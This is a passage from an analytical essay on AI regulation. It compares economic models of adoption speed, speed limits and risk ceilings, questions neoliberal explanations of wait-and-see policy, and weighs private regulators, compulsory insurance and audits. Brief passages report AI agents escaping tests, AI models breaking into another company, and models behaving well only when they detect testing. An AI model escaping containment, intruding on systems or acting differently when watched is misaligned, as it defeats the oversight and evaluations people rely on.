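In the January 2024 draft of the paper, the denominator of this formula is d − δb, which would raise the limit to 0.61. This appears to be a sign error, because the draft's own expression for the value of adoption gives a plus sign. Following the printed formula would mean adopting at a 50% chance of harm, where the underlying calculation gives a loss of 0.55.

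If adoption is irreversible, the value of adopting a share x in the first period is

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b) × x(1 − x)

The first part is what adoption would be worth if nobody learned anything. The second is the value of learning. It is zero when x is 0, because there is nothing to learn from, and zero again when x is 1, because by then nobody can act on the news. The best share lies in between:

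x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/[2δμ(d − b)] = 0.5 + 0.2/1.08 ≈ 0.69

The draft's formula for this case doesn't match its objective either, and would give about 94%. Neither error affects the general conclusion that learning by doing usually favours faster adoption, especially when adoption is reversible. Gans repeated that conclusion in the abstract of the version published in 2025.

In this example, a government would also gain far more from making AI easier to withdraw than from fine-tuning the speed of adoption. When adoption is irreversible, choosing the best share instead of full adoption raises the value only from 0.38 to 0.43. Being able to reverse adoption raises it to 0.92. This supports Collingridge's advice to choose technologies whose mistakes a society can correct.

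Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the journal's summary for general readers, describes the result as turning the precautionary argument on its head. That goes too far, because it assumes that the amount people learn is in proportion to the number of users. If a well-designed trial with a tenth of the users revealed the truth for certain, then even with irreversible adoption it would be worth

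0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 3) ≈ 0.69

which beats the 0.43 from adopting 69% at once. Gans himself prefers small experiments to a general pause. But the harms that he thinks laboratories will miss, such as the effect of a new social media algorithm on how people behave, may also be invisible in a small trial if they appear only when most people are using the product.

Gans compares this with "lab learning", his name for the assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model that people learn without adopting. If adoption is reversible, lab learning does not affect how much to adopt in the first period, because the regulator can respond to any findings in the next period. Lab learning is a reason to delay only when adoption is hard to undo.

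Gans also points out that countries can learn from one another's experience. Each government then has a reason to let others go first, so together they may learn too little, and if every country waited, none would produce the evidence. By this argument, wait-and-see is more attractive for Australia than for the United States, because Australia can watch what happens to American users.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

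In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow both kinds of learning at once. People may also learn some things only from the two together, such as a side effect that becomes visible only after many people have used a product for years.

A firm chooses the scale of the technology at each date and can never reduce it. The technology is either good or bad for society, and a larger scale increases the gain or loss. The firm may know more than the regulator. The firm takes more risk than society would like, either because other people bear part of the harm or because the firm keeps an outsized share of the gains.

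Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology itself, given what it knows so far, and caps the firm at that scale. Below the limit, the firm pays nothing and may do as it likes. The limit rises when the news about harms is good but doesn't fall when the news is bad, because the scale cannot be reduced.

They prove that this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee. For example, suppose society would gain 10 from the next step up in scale if the technology is good and lose 20 if it is bad. The firm counts only half of any loss. The regulator thinks the technology is good with probability 0.8, so it expects a net gain of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 and allows the step.

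If the firm now runs a private test and the result lowers the probability to 0.4, the firm expects 4 − 6 = −2 and stops. Society is better off, because its expected payoff from continuing would have been −8. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, so any result bad enough to stop the firm should concern society even more.

If a result lowers the probability only to 0.6, the firm still expects to gain 2 and goes ahead, though society expects to lose 2. But if the regulator's estimate of 0.8 was sound, the probabilities after the test must average 0.8. If the test lowers the probability to 0.6 half the time, it must show that the technology is certainly good the other half. Society then expects −2 or 10, which averages to the 4 that the regulator originally expected. The firm's private knowledge can raise society's expected payoff above 4 but cannot push it below.

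No other rule can guarantee more, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case no one can do better than the regulator's best plan. The guarantee holds only on average, and in the example the technology is still bad one time in five.

The second theorem shows that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only "time-consistent" rule that also gives the best guarantee, whatever the firm knows or wants. A rule is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator could not replace the rest of it with one that does at least as well in every case and better in some, and so has no reason to abandon it.

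A rule that promises a rebate to firms that scale up to the limit can also fail, because the promise is not credible. A firm that hesitates to scale up probably has bad news, and the regulator would do better to let it stop than to pay it to continue. The firm can foresee that the regulator will withdraw the rebate, so the promise gives it no reason to scale up. A speed limit avoids this problem because it involves no such promise.

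Time-consistency means only that a regulator who cares about society has no better plan to switch to, not that a minister will resist lobbying. The result also depends on firms being more willing to take risks than society, but some firms are too cautious. For example, an upper limit on sales would not have brought back the suppliers that stopped selling materials for medical implants because they feared lawsuits.

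Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limit for AI should be. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling up had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, before OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into another company. A regulator using their rule would have had to decide whether that news was bad enough to keep the limit where it was.

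### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) takes the danger as given and instead studies a regulator who doesn't know how much protection safety research will provide. The regulator wants to promise that the risk of catastrophe will never exceed a monthly ceiling, and that no stage of AI development will arrive more than a year late, so that a foreign rival cannot overtake.

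An AI laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research to make models more capable, and safety research. The monthly risk in Gan's model is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The term h(F) is the danger of using a model that capable, and k(F) is the danger of each step towards a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and every increase of about 0.69 in S halves the risk.

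The numbers come mainly from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to get from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. Without any safety knowledge, the danger of merely having the final model in use would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the laboratory needs about 5.8 halvings. If all its computing power went to safety research, each would take 2.9 months:

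5.8 × 2.9 ≈ 17 months

The extra year brings the time available to 30 months, so keeping both promises is impossible if safety research is less than about 0.57 (17/30) times as productive as in Gan's central estimate.

Gan then describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 0.69 of that estimate. The laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Development then takes one eighth of the laboratory's computing power instead of one half, because computing power quadruples in a year, and the rest still goes to safety. The chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of it for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is this low only because the services become so valuable afterwards.

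The 75% risk at full speed is an input to the model. Gan took it from the AI Futures Project, and also cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates are 5% to 10%. The central estimate of the productivity of safety research also relies on the group's judgment, in this case that a particular safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Nobody has measured either figure. If the risk at full speed were 10% and every danger in the model shrank in proportion, the same policy would leave a risk of about 0.6%. Customers would still give up 13% of services, but to remove about 9 percentage points of risk instead of 67. That tradeoff is much less favorable, though it might still be worthwhile when the catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control.

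Some of the results don't depend on these guesses. A ceiling on monthly risk doesn't by itself guarantee a low total risk. Thirty months at Gan's ceiling would allow a 77% chance of catastrophe, and the policy does better only because the risk stays far below the ceiling most of the time. Gan also proves that if safety research achieves nothing, slowing AI down by permanently giving capability research a smaller share of computing power makes catastrophe more likely, because people spend longer living with dangerous models. In the numerical example, one such rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

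### Facts that would decide between the models

| Model | How people learn | Can they go back? | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting, at a fixed rate | Some sectors cannot | Adopt gradually, starting with the least harmful sectors |
| Gans | By using AI, or in a laboratory | Yes in one version, no in the other | If people learn by use, adopt fully when adoption is reversible and often partly when it isn't |
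| Koh and Sanguanmoo | By use and by waiting | No | Cap the scale and raise the cap as evidence allows |
| Gan | Safety research adds protection | No, after a catastrophe | Do safety research first, then develop within the deadline |

All four conclusions can be right, each for a different kind of AI. The most useful fact about a product is whether its harms first appear before or after release. The agents that escaped from tests in 2026 did so before they were sold, which favours learning before release. Some models behave well in tests because they detect signs of testing, which favours learning from use. A regulator could begin to find out which kind of learning matters more by recording, for every serious flaw, whether the developer found it before release or users found it afterwards. If developers find nearly all of them first, Gans's reason for haste is weak. The record would omit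 flaws that nobody has found, but would still be better than assuming an answer.

Reversibility also differs between products. Gans's reversible case fits models hosted by their developer, and his irreversible case fits models whose weights have been published. But a hosted model can also be hard to give up once people depend on it. If a hospital has dismissed the staff who used to do the work, being able to switch the model off is of limited use.

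Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to slow adoption when progress is faster depends on damage growing with AI's ability and outweighing the benefits. Researchers could test whether particular harms grow with ability, for example by comparing what criminals achieve with older and newer models. Gan's model needs an estimate of how much a month of safety research reduces risk, which is still unknown. Gan shows that even a modest lower limit on this effect would be valuable, because a regulator who could rule out anything below the central estimate could keep both promises while giving up 4.1% of five-year services instead of 13%.

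### Adding a government that makes mistakes

None of the four models includes government failure. In each, the regulator wants what is best for society and carries out its plan. Gans's numbers show how much the results depend on this assumption.

With a 35% chance of harm and reversible adoption, full adoption is worth 1 − 1.4 + 0.9 × 0.65 ≈ 0.19, so a regulator should allow it in order to learn. But this assumes that the regulator withdraws AI if it proves harmful. Let f be the chance that the harm becomes obvious and the government still does nothing, perhaps because the industry has become too powerful. That adds an expected loss of

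0.9 × 0.35 × 3 × f ≈ 0.95f

If f is above about one in five, the loss exceeds the gain, and the regulator should not have allowed AI in the first place.

Government failure can also undermine the case for delay. In the earlier example with a 20% chance of harm and irreversible adoption, if a year of laboratory work would reveal whether the technology is harmful, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, against 0.38 for adopting everywhere at once. Waiting is worth less if the ban on adoption might stay in place even after the research finds no harm. If the chance of that exceeds about 47%, adopting everywhere at once is better.

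A government therefore has a reason to be stricter at the start if it is slow to withdraw harmful products, and more permissive if it is slow to repeal its own rules. The Federal Reserve's inaction on mortgage lending is an example of the first problem. Many governments have both, and nobody has estimated how likely either problem is with AI.

The other instruments also have weaknesses. Officials who set a different tax or ban for each sector give every sector a reason to lobby, and Stigler would have expected the best-organised industries to end up exempt. A speed limit is simpler, but a dominant firm might welcome one that stopped its rivals from catching up. Gan's policy requires inspectors to tell safety research from capability research, which Gan admits is hard, and a laboratory would have a strong reason to relabel its work.

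Marginal Revolution raised the possibility that a central regulator could make AI more dangerous, for example by driving development into open-source forms that are harder to monitor. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that regulation cannot affect the chance of a disaster, so a rule in their model can be too strict but cannot make AI more dangerous. For the same reason, the model leaves out rules that make AI safer to use. Acemoglu and Lensman note that if regulation could prevent misuse, faster adoption might become the best policy.

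## Whether neoliberalism explains the stance, and what could replace it

Critics on the left often blame neoliberalism for wait-and-see, but governments have several other reasons to wait. Some of the best-developed alternatives to waiting also come from people who trust markets, so ending wait-and-see may not require defeating neoliberalism first.

### The case that AI policy is neoliberal

Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025) make a sweeping version of this claim in *AI Policy for Whom?*. They argue that neoliberal ideology dominates AI policy almost everywhere, and that it assumes people are self-sufficient individuals who choose rationally and markets are efficient. Their main examples are the EU's AI Act, its data protection law (GDPR) and the OECD's AI principles.

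The AI Act is a surprising choice, since it bans some uses of AI before they have hurt anyone. Ericson and colleagues object to its form. They say it measures harm mainly by the effect on particular users, and protects vulnerable groups only as exceptions to a rule written for self-reliant individuals. Companies document their own compliance, and the penalties are mostly fines, on the assumption that financial incentives will correct a company's behaviour. They add that under GDPR a person's consent makes data collection legitimate, although hardly anyone can understand what they are agreeing to.

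They also connect neoliberalism with waiting. If officials expect markets to meet every need, they will not step in until a technology has done damage, when the law can only repair the harm. By then the technology is widespread and much harder to control, as Collingridge warned.

The criticism of consent is convincing, but the historical claim about neoliberalism is much weaker. Ericson and colleagues trace individualism to John Locke and faith in reason to the Enlightenment, so these assumptions are centuries older than neoliberalism. They find the same assumptions in the rules of China and South Korea. If the label "neoliberal" fits both China and the United States, it cannot explain why China regulated early while the United States held back. Ericson and colleagues also don't explain how they chose their texts or what a law free of neoliberalism would have looked like. The AI Act even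 allows the Commission to restrict a model's sale, which is close to one of the non-monetary sanctions they recommend.

### Other reasons to wait

One rival explanation is competition with China. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws reads, "We are in a race with adversaries for supremacy," as quoted in Harvard Magazine's *At Harvard, AI Meets “Post-Neoliberalism”*. A president can believe this without holding any view on whether markets work. The belief is closer to mercantilism, the older doctrine that treats trade as a contest between states, than to neoliberalism. A mercantilist would subsidise national champions as well as exempting them from rules.

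The argument from rivalry also relies on a doubtful picture of China. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a Chinese technical standard that requires developers to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. American developers face no comparable federal rule.

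Lobbying could also explain the wait-and-see stance, and it fits Altman's reversal on licensing between 2023 and 2025. But *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI. Stigler's theory could explain this too, since an established firm may want rules that its rivals cannot afford to follow. If self-interest can lead companies to lobby either for or against regulation, we cannot predict whether a government will wait just from the fact that companies lobby.

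Officials may also wait simply because they do not know enough. Insurers are a useful comparison because they risk their own money. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers facing a small, new risk usually sell limited cover without studying it much, then wait for claims. They cannot wait for claims from a catastrophic risk, because the first one might ruin them, so they tend to leave the market, or to study the danger beforehand if the government makes them stay.

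Neoliberalism is not needed to explain why insurers behave this way. A government that waited only out of ignorance would presumably also act first on the largest risks. Britain's promised bill targeted the most powerful models, but its delay had little to do with ignorance.

Finally, people can distrust regulators for reasons other than Stigler's theory. Hadfield and Clark recall that government inspectors repeatedly reported weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed. Someone who remembers this might support a rule on AI if a competent agency could enforce it, whereas a follower of Stigler would expect even a competent agency to end up serving the industry.

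### When the state buys shares

The federal government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel and in dozens of smaller projects, mostly in mining and similar industries, and it takes a large share of the profits from some chip exports. The historian Slobodian, in *Post-Neoliberalism is the New Centrism*, considers this a notable break with neoliberal principles. The export-control letter to Anthropic also fits those principles badly, since Friedman wanted general rules. Phenomenal World (2025) observes that policymakers once dismissed such measures as "picking winners" and now discuss industrial policy openly.

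Slobodian also sees a government so closely tied to the largest technology companies that he wonders whether to call it "hyper-neoliberal" instead. Oman Observer's *The post-neoliberal consensus is here* (2025), a reprinted column, uses the term "crony state capitalism". That seems the better name, because the strong state that Mirowski and Plehwe describe was meant to build markets, and taking a share of one company's export profits does not build them.

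Public ownership also gives the state a financial reason to wait, regardless of doctrine. If the state owns a tenth of a company, the Treasury bears about a tenth of what a safety rule costs that company. Officials who would have ignored the company's complaints may listen when the Treasury objects.

Neoliberalism therefore cannot explain American AI policy as a whole. It may still explain parts of that policy, such as the presumption against new agencies, which has survived even though Washington has largely abandoned free trade.

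### Telling influence from resemblance

A policy resembles neoliberalism if a neoliberal would approve of it. To show that neoliberal ideas influenced the policy, a historian has to show that officials would have acted differently without them.

Statements in praise of innovation are weak evidence of this. Suppose a government of sincere believers would make such a statement 90% of the time, and a government that merely wanted to please the industry would do so 80% of the time. A historian who began with even odds should then raise the probability of sincere belief only to

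0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

A decision that hurts the industry is much stronger evidence about whether policymakers believe in neoliberalism. If believers have a 60% chance of refusing a subsidy the industry wants, and others have a 10% chance, a refusal raises the probability of belief from 50% to about 86%. By this standard, the Intel stake counts against the neoliberal explanation.

Drafts or letters showing that the idea for the 2025 moratorium on state laws came from Thierer's "learning period" would also help. They would be much better evidence than the similarity between the two. Economists' influence is easier to establish in Clinton's 1993 order, because the words "private markets" are in the text and agencies have had to apply them ever since.

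Historians could also compare countries whose interests differ. National rivalry explains less in Australia, which has no company competing with China to build the most advanced models. Yet its Productivity Commission made the fullest economic argument for patience, so Australia is probably the best case for the influence of ideas. But Australia also has a selfish reason to wait, given Gans's point about learning from other countries.

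The evidence so far suggests that market economics shaped how officials justify waiting and the procedures they must follow before regulating. There is much less evidence that it determined when they acted.

### What critics on the left and right want instead

In December 2025 Harvard's Ash Center held the conference "After Neoliberalism: From Left to Right". Its organiser, the political theorist Danielle Allen, defined neoliberalism as trade liberalisation, globalisation and reliance on markets to solve problems, and thought it was over "because politics has gotten rid of it", according to The Editors' *Heritage Foundation Christian Touts “Tech-Free Sabbaths” at Harvard Conference*. Furman, the economist who had questioned Berman's account of economists' power, objected that it made little sense to group Reagan, Clinton and Obama together.

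The Oman Observer column, published a few days later, found that much of the American left and right now agreed that economic power is too concentrated, that the people and regions neoliberalism left behind need good jobs, and that government should actively shape the economy.

They disagree about what is wrong with technology companies. The left-wing speakers talked mostly about who owns the companies and who profits from them. Matt Stoller, of the American Economic Liberties Project, said that returns on capital were too high and that Mark Zuckerberg had too much power. In *After Neoliberalism*, the law professor Benkler called for "significant decommodification of basic needs" and for greater social control of labour markets, credit, knowledge and infrastructure.

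On the right, Emma Waters of the Heritage Foundation worried more about how technology affects people's character. She complained that companies build first and consult ethicists later, and wanted policymakers to judge a technology by its moral consequences. Oren Cass, of the conservative think tank American Compass, proposed subsidising low-wage work, according to the Ash Center's *After Neoliberalism From Left to Right*.

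If a chatbot's users owned the company that made it, Stoller might be satisfied, but Waters could still object, for instance because children confided in the chatbot instead of in their parents. Neither needs to identify a market failure to object, since both have reasons other than efficiency.

Allison Schrager of the Manhattan Institute defended the existing system, noting that 60% of Americans own stock and so share in the companies' success. This is a fair reply to the claim that only billionaires benefit, but the figure does not show how much stock most of these Americans own. Slobodian was unimpressed with the whole event, partly because speakers who wanted to curb financial markets offered no practical way to do so.

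### Steering technology from the start

The economist Mariana Mazzucato offers the best-known alternative to correcting market failures. In a 2024 article for Project Syndicate, she and Fausto Gernone argued that governments should help create markets, not only repair them afterwards. Whoever pays for innovation early can influence its direction.

Their main example is the internet. The US Defense Department's research agency helped design it as a neutral network that would carry anyone's data, so later inventors could use it without asking permission. Private companies might not have made the same choice. In 1955 AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, persuaded the regulator to ban another firm's device for reducing noise on the line.

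A government could invest directly in AI, use its own purchases to create demand, and attach conditions to its support, such as openness, labour standards or a share of the profits. But a developer will turn down the support if the conditions cost it more than the support is worth. The richest companies, which build the most advanced models, can most easily do so.

The AT&T case is also awkward for Mazzucato and Gernone, because a public agency imposed the ban. Officials who direct investment can favour a well-connected firm just as easily, or commit a country to the wrong design, as the US Navy may have done with light-water reactors. The Oman Observer column supports industrial policy but warns that it goes badly wrong when it serves narrow corporate interests. Mazzucato's approach is most convincing where the state funds work private firms would neglect, such as research into AI's harms.

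Acemoglu, whose model of gradual adoption also supports early action, argued at the Harvard conference that government should guide innovation without smothering it. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Simon Johnson had complained that companies put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into making them more productive. They partly blamed the American tax system, which taxes labour more heavily than equipment and software.

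Suppose a task costs 100 in wages or 110 in machine costs, and the employer pays 25% tax on wages but 5% on the machine. The worker costs 125 and the machine 115.5, so the employer automates the task even though the machine uses more resources. With equal tax rates, the employer would keep the worker.

Hayek's argument about knowledge has little force against equalising the rates, because officials would not need to know which inventions are good for workers. It has more force against subsidies for "worker-friendly" AI, because officials would have to recognise such a system before anyone had used it. A tool that helps an experienced nurse, for example, may later allow the hospital to hire fewer nurses.

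Ericson and colleagues want policy to be openly anti-capitalist. They propose public computing centres, pools of data that communities control, and state-funded AI laboratories modelled on public broadcasters. They would limit lobbying and the movement of staff between companies and government, and let workers bargain over the AI systems that monitor them. They acknowledge that many of these measures already exist in other industries in capitalist countries. A reader can therefore support the measures without opposing capitalism.

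Their broader claim, that harm comes from the pursuit of profit, probably explains why a company would hide bad results or release a product early, but it does not explain the incident at Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body. A public AI laboratory would need outside inspection too, and ministers might be reluctant to close one they had paid for.

### Private regulators with public targets

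People who trust markets can also act before a technology causes harm. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic want the state to set the goals of regulation and let private companies compete to find ways of meeting them. They first proposed this in 2019, before most people had heard of large language models.

Under their scheme, a government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would license several private regulators that showed they could achieve it, and every carmaker would have to hire one. A private regulator might analyse data from the cars to spot dangerous behaviour, then require changes to the software. Carmakers could switch to a cheaper or more convenient regulator, but every regulator would have to meet the public target or lose its licence.

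Hadfield and Clark think that ordinary agencies lack the technical skill to keep up with AI, and that industry standards leave choices about safety and fairness to people voters cannot remove. They hope a guaranteed market would attract engineers and investors to regulation. This market would also apply Hayek's idea of competition as discovery to the rules themselves, so nobody would have to know in advance which method of supervision works best.

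A private regulator is tempted to go easy on its customers. Suppose leniency would bring in extra business worth 10, but the regulator would lose a licence worth 100 if the government caught it. It will be lenient unless it expects to be caught more than 10% of the time. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit-rating agencies that approved bad mortgage securities before 2008, when the law shielded them from liability and no government body formally supervised them. Hadfield and Clark concede that their model cannot work if politicians do not want to regulate.

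It also needs enough customers. Two or three developers cannot support a competitive market of regulators, yet only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. The target must also be measurable. Officials can count car crashes, but they cannot wait for an attack to learn whether an AI model helps terrorists make biological weapons. For that risk, Hadfield and Clark would have experts decide whether a testing company's work justifies "high confidence" in a model's safety. This is reasonable, but it depends on the experts' judgement of the methods and loses much of the advantage of setting outcomes.

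### Insurance that developers must buy

Compulsory insurance addresses Shavell's problem of firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause. In the earlier example, a firm with assets of 20 would not spend 5 on a safety measure that would remove a 10% chance of causing 100 in harm. If the law required full insurance, a fair premium would be 10 without the measure and nothing with it, so the firm would adopt the measure.

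This works only if the insurer can tell whether the measure is in place. If it cannot, it charges 10 either way. Because the insurance now also protects the firm's own 20, the firm has even less reason to pay for safety than before, a problem economists call moral hazard.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, reviewed other industries to find out when insurers overcome moral hazard. They do best when they have a few large clients, the possible losses are very large, and the law is clear about who must pay. Specialised insurers do better than general ones, as do mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and bases premiums partly on what the inspectors find.

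The evidence on pollution fits this pattern. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have made it worse, while insurance against disasters such as leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced them. Insurers can also reduce their losses by making it harder for victims to sue. Some cyber insurers, for example, hire lawyers who keep damaging information hidden. If AI insurers did the same, a government already short of evidence about AI would find it harder to get.

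Trout therefore thinks that the design of an insurance requirement matters a great deal, and contrasts two versions.

| | Likely to achieve little | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and users of AI | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms covered | Many, including small, frequent accidents | Named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure |
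| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Insuring through the developer's own subsidiary | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Probable insurers | Several rivals that wait for claims data | One specialist that studies the danger beforehand |

Insurers are unlikely to offer the recommended cover voluntarily. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through business liability policies. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) argues that policymakers should reverse this because insurance would speed up the use of AI. Trout expects the market to fail well before cover reaches $2 billion, and wants the government to press developers to form a mutual insurer. If that fails, Trout would have the government force insurers to cover developers jointly.

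*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual that would enforce standards, review its members' incidents and fund shared safety research. Each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to watch them. But the mutual would also be a club of leading developers that sets standards, which Gomez called a cartel, so smaller companies would need a right to join on fair terms.

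The premium for such a new risk might be 10% of the cover, or $200 million a year for $2 billion. The largest developers could afford that, but in the worst cases the policy would fall far short. If a disaster did $100 billion of damage, it would pay for a fiftieth of it. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

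Nobody has the claims data to set the premium accurately either. Trout finds that insurers price known dangers fairly well, even rare ones, but were unprepared for the attacks of September 2001 and the long business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic. Public agencies did not foresee these events either, so this is a weak argument for preferring an agency to an insurer, though a better one for not relying on insurance alone.

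The Trump administration has also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Without an insurance requirement, that policy would not solve Shavell's problem.

### Audits and public contracts

Audits are cheaper than a full system of private regulators and, unlike insurance, do not require anyone to price the danger. Illinois's new law and the White House accord both call for them. But as with the rating agencies, an auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to overlook problems. The state could assign the auditors and still make developers pay, so auditors would compete for the state's approval instead of the developer's.

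Governments can also use their purchasing to influence AI developers. A health service could refuse to buy AI from any developer that does not report serious incidents, much as a careful private customer might. Ericson and colleagues list exclusion from public contracts among their preferred sanctions, and free-market advocates could accept this, since nobody has to sell to the state. Such an exclusion often needs no new statute, so officials can introduce it faster than a licensing law.

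Conditions on government contracts do not affect developers that can do without public customers. Officials can also use contracts to punish a company for other reasons, as some already suspect the administration of doing in its dispute with Anthropic over military work. Publishing the conditions before inviting bids, and applying them to every bidder, would make this abuse easier to detect.
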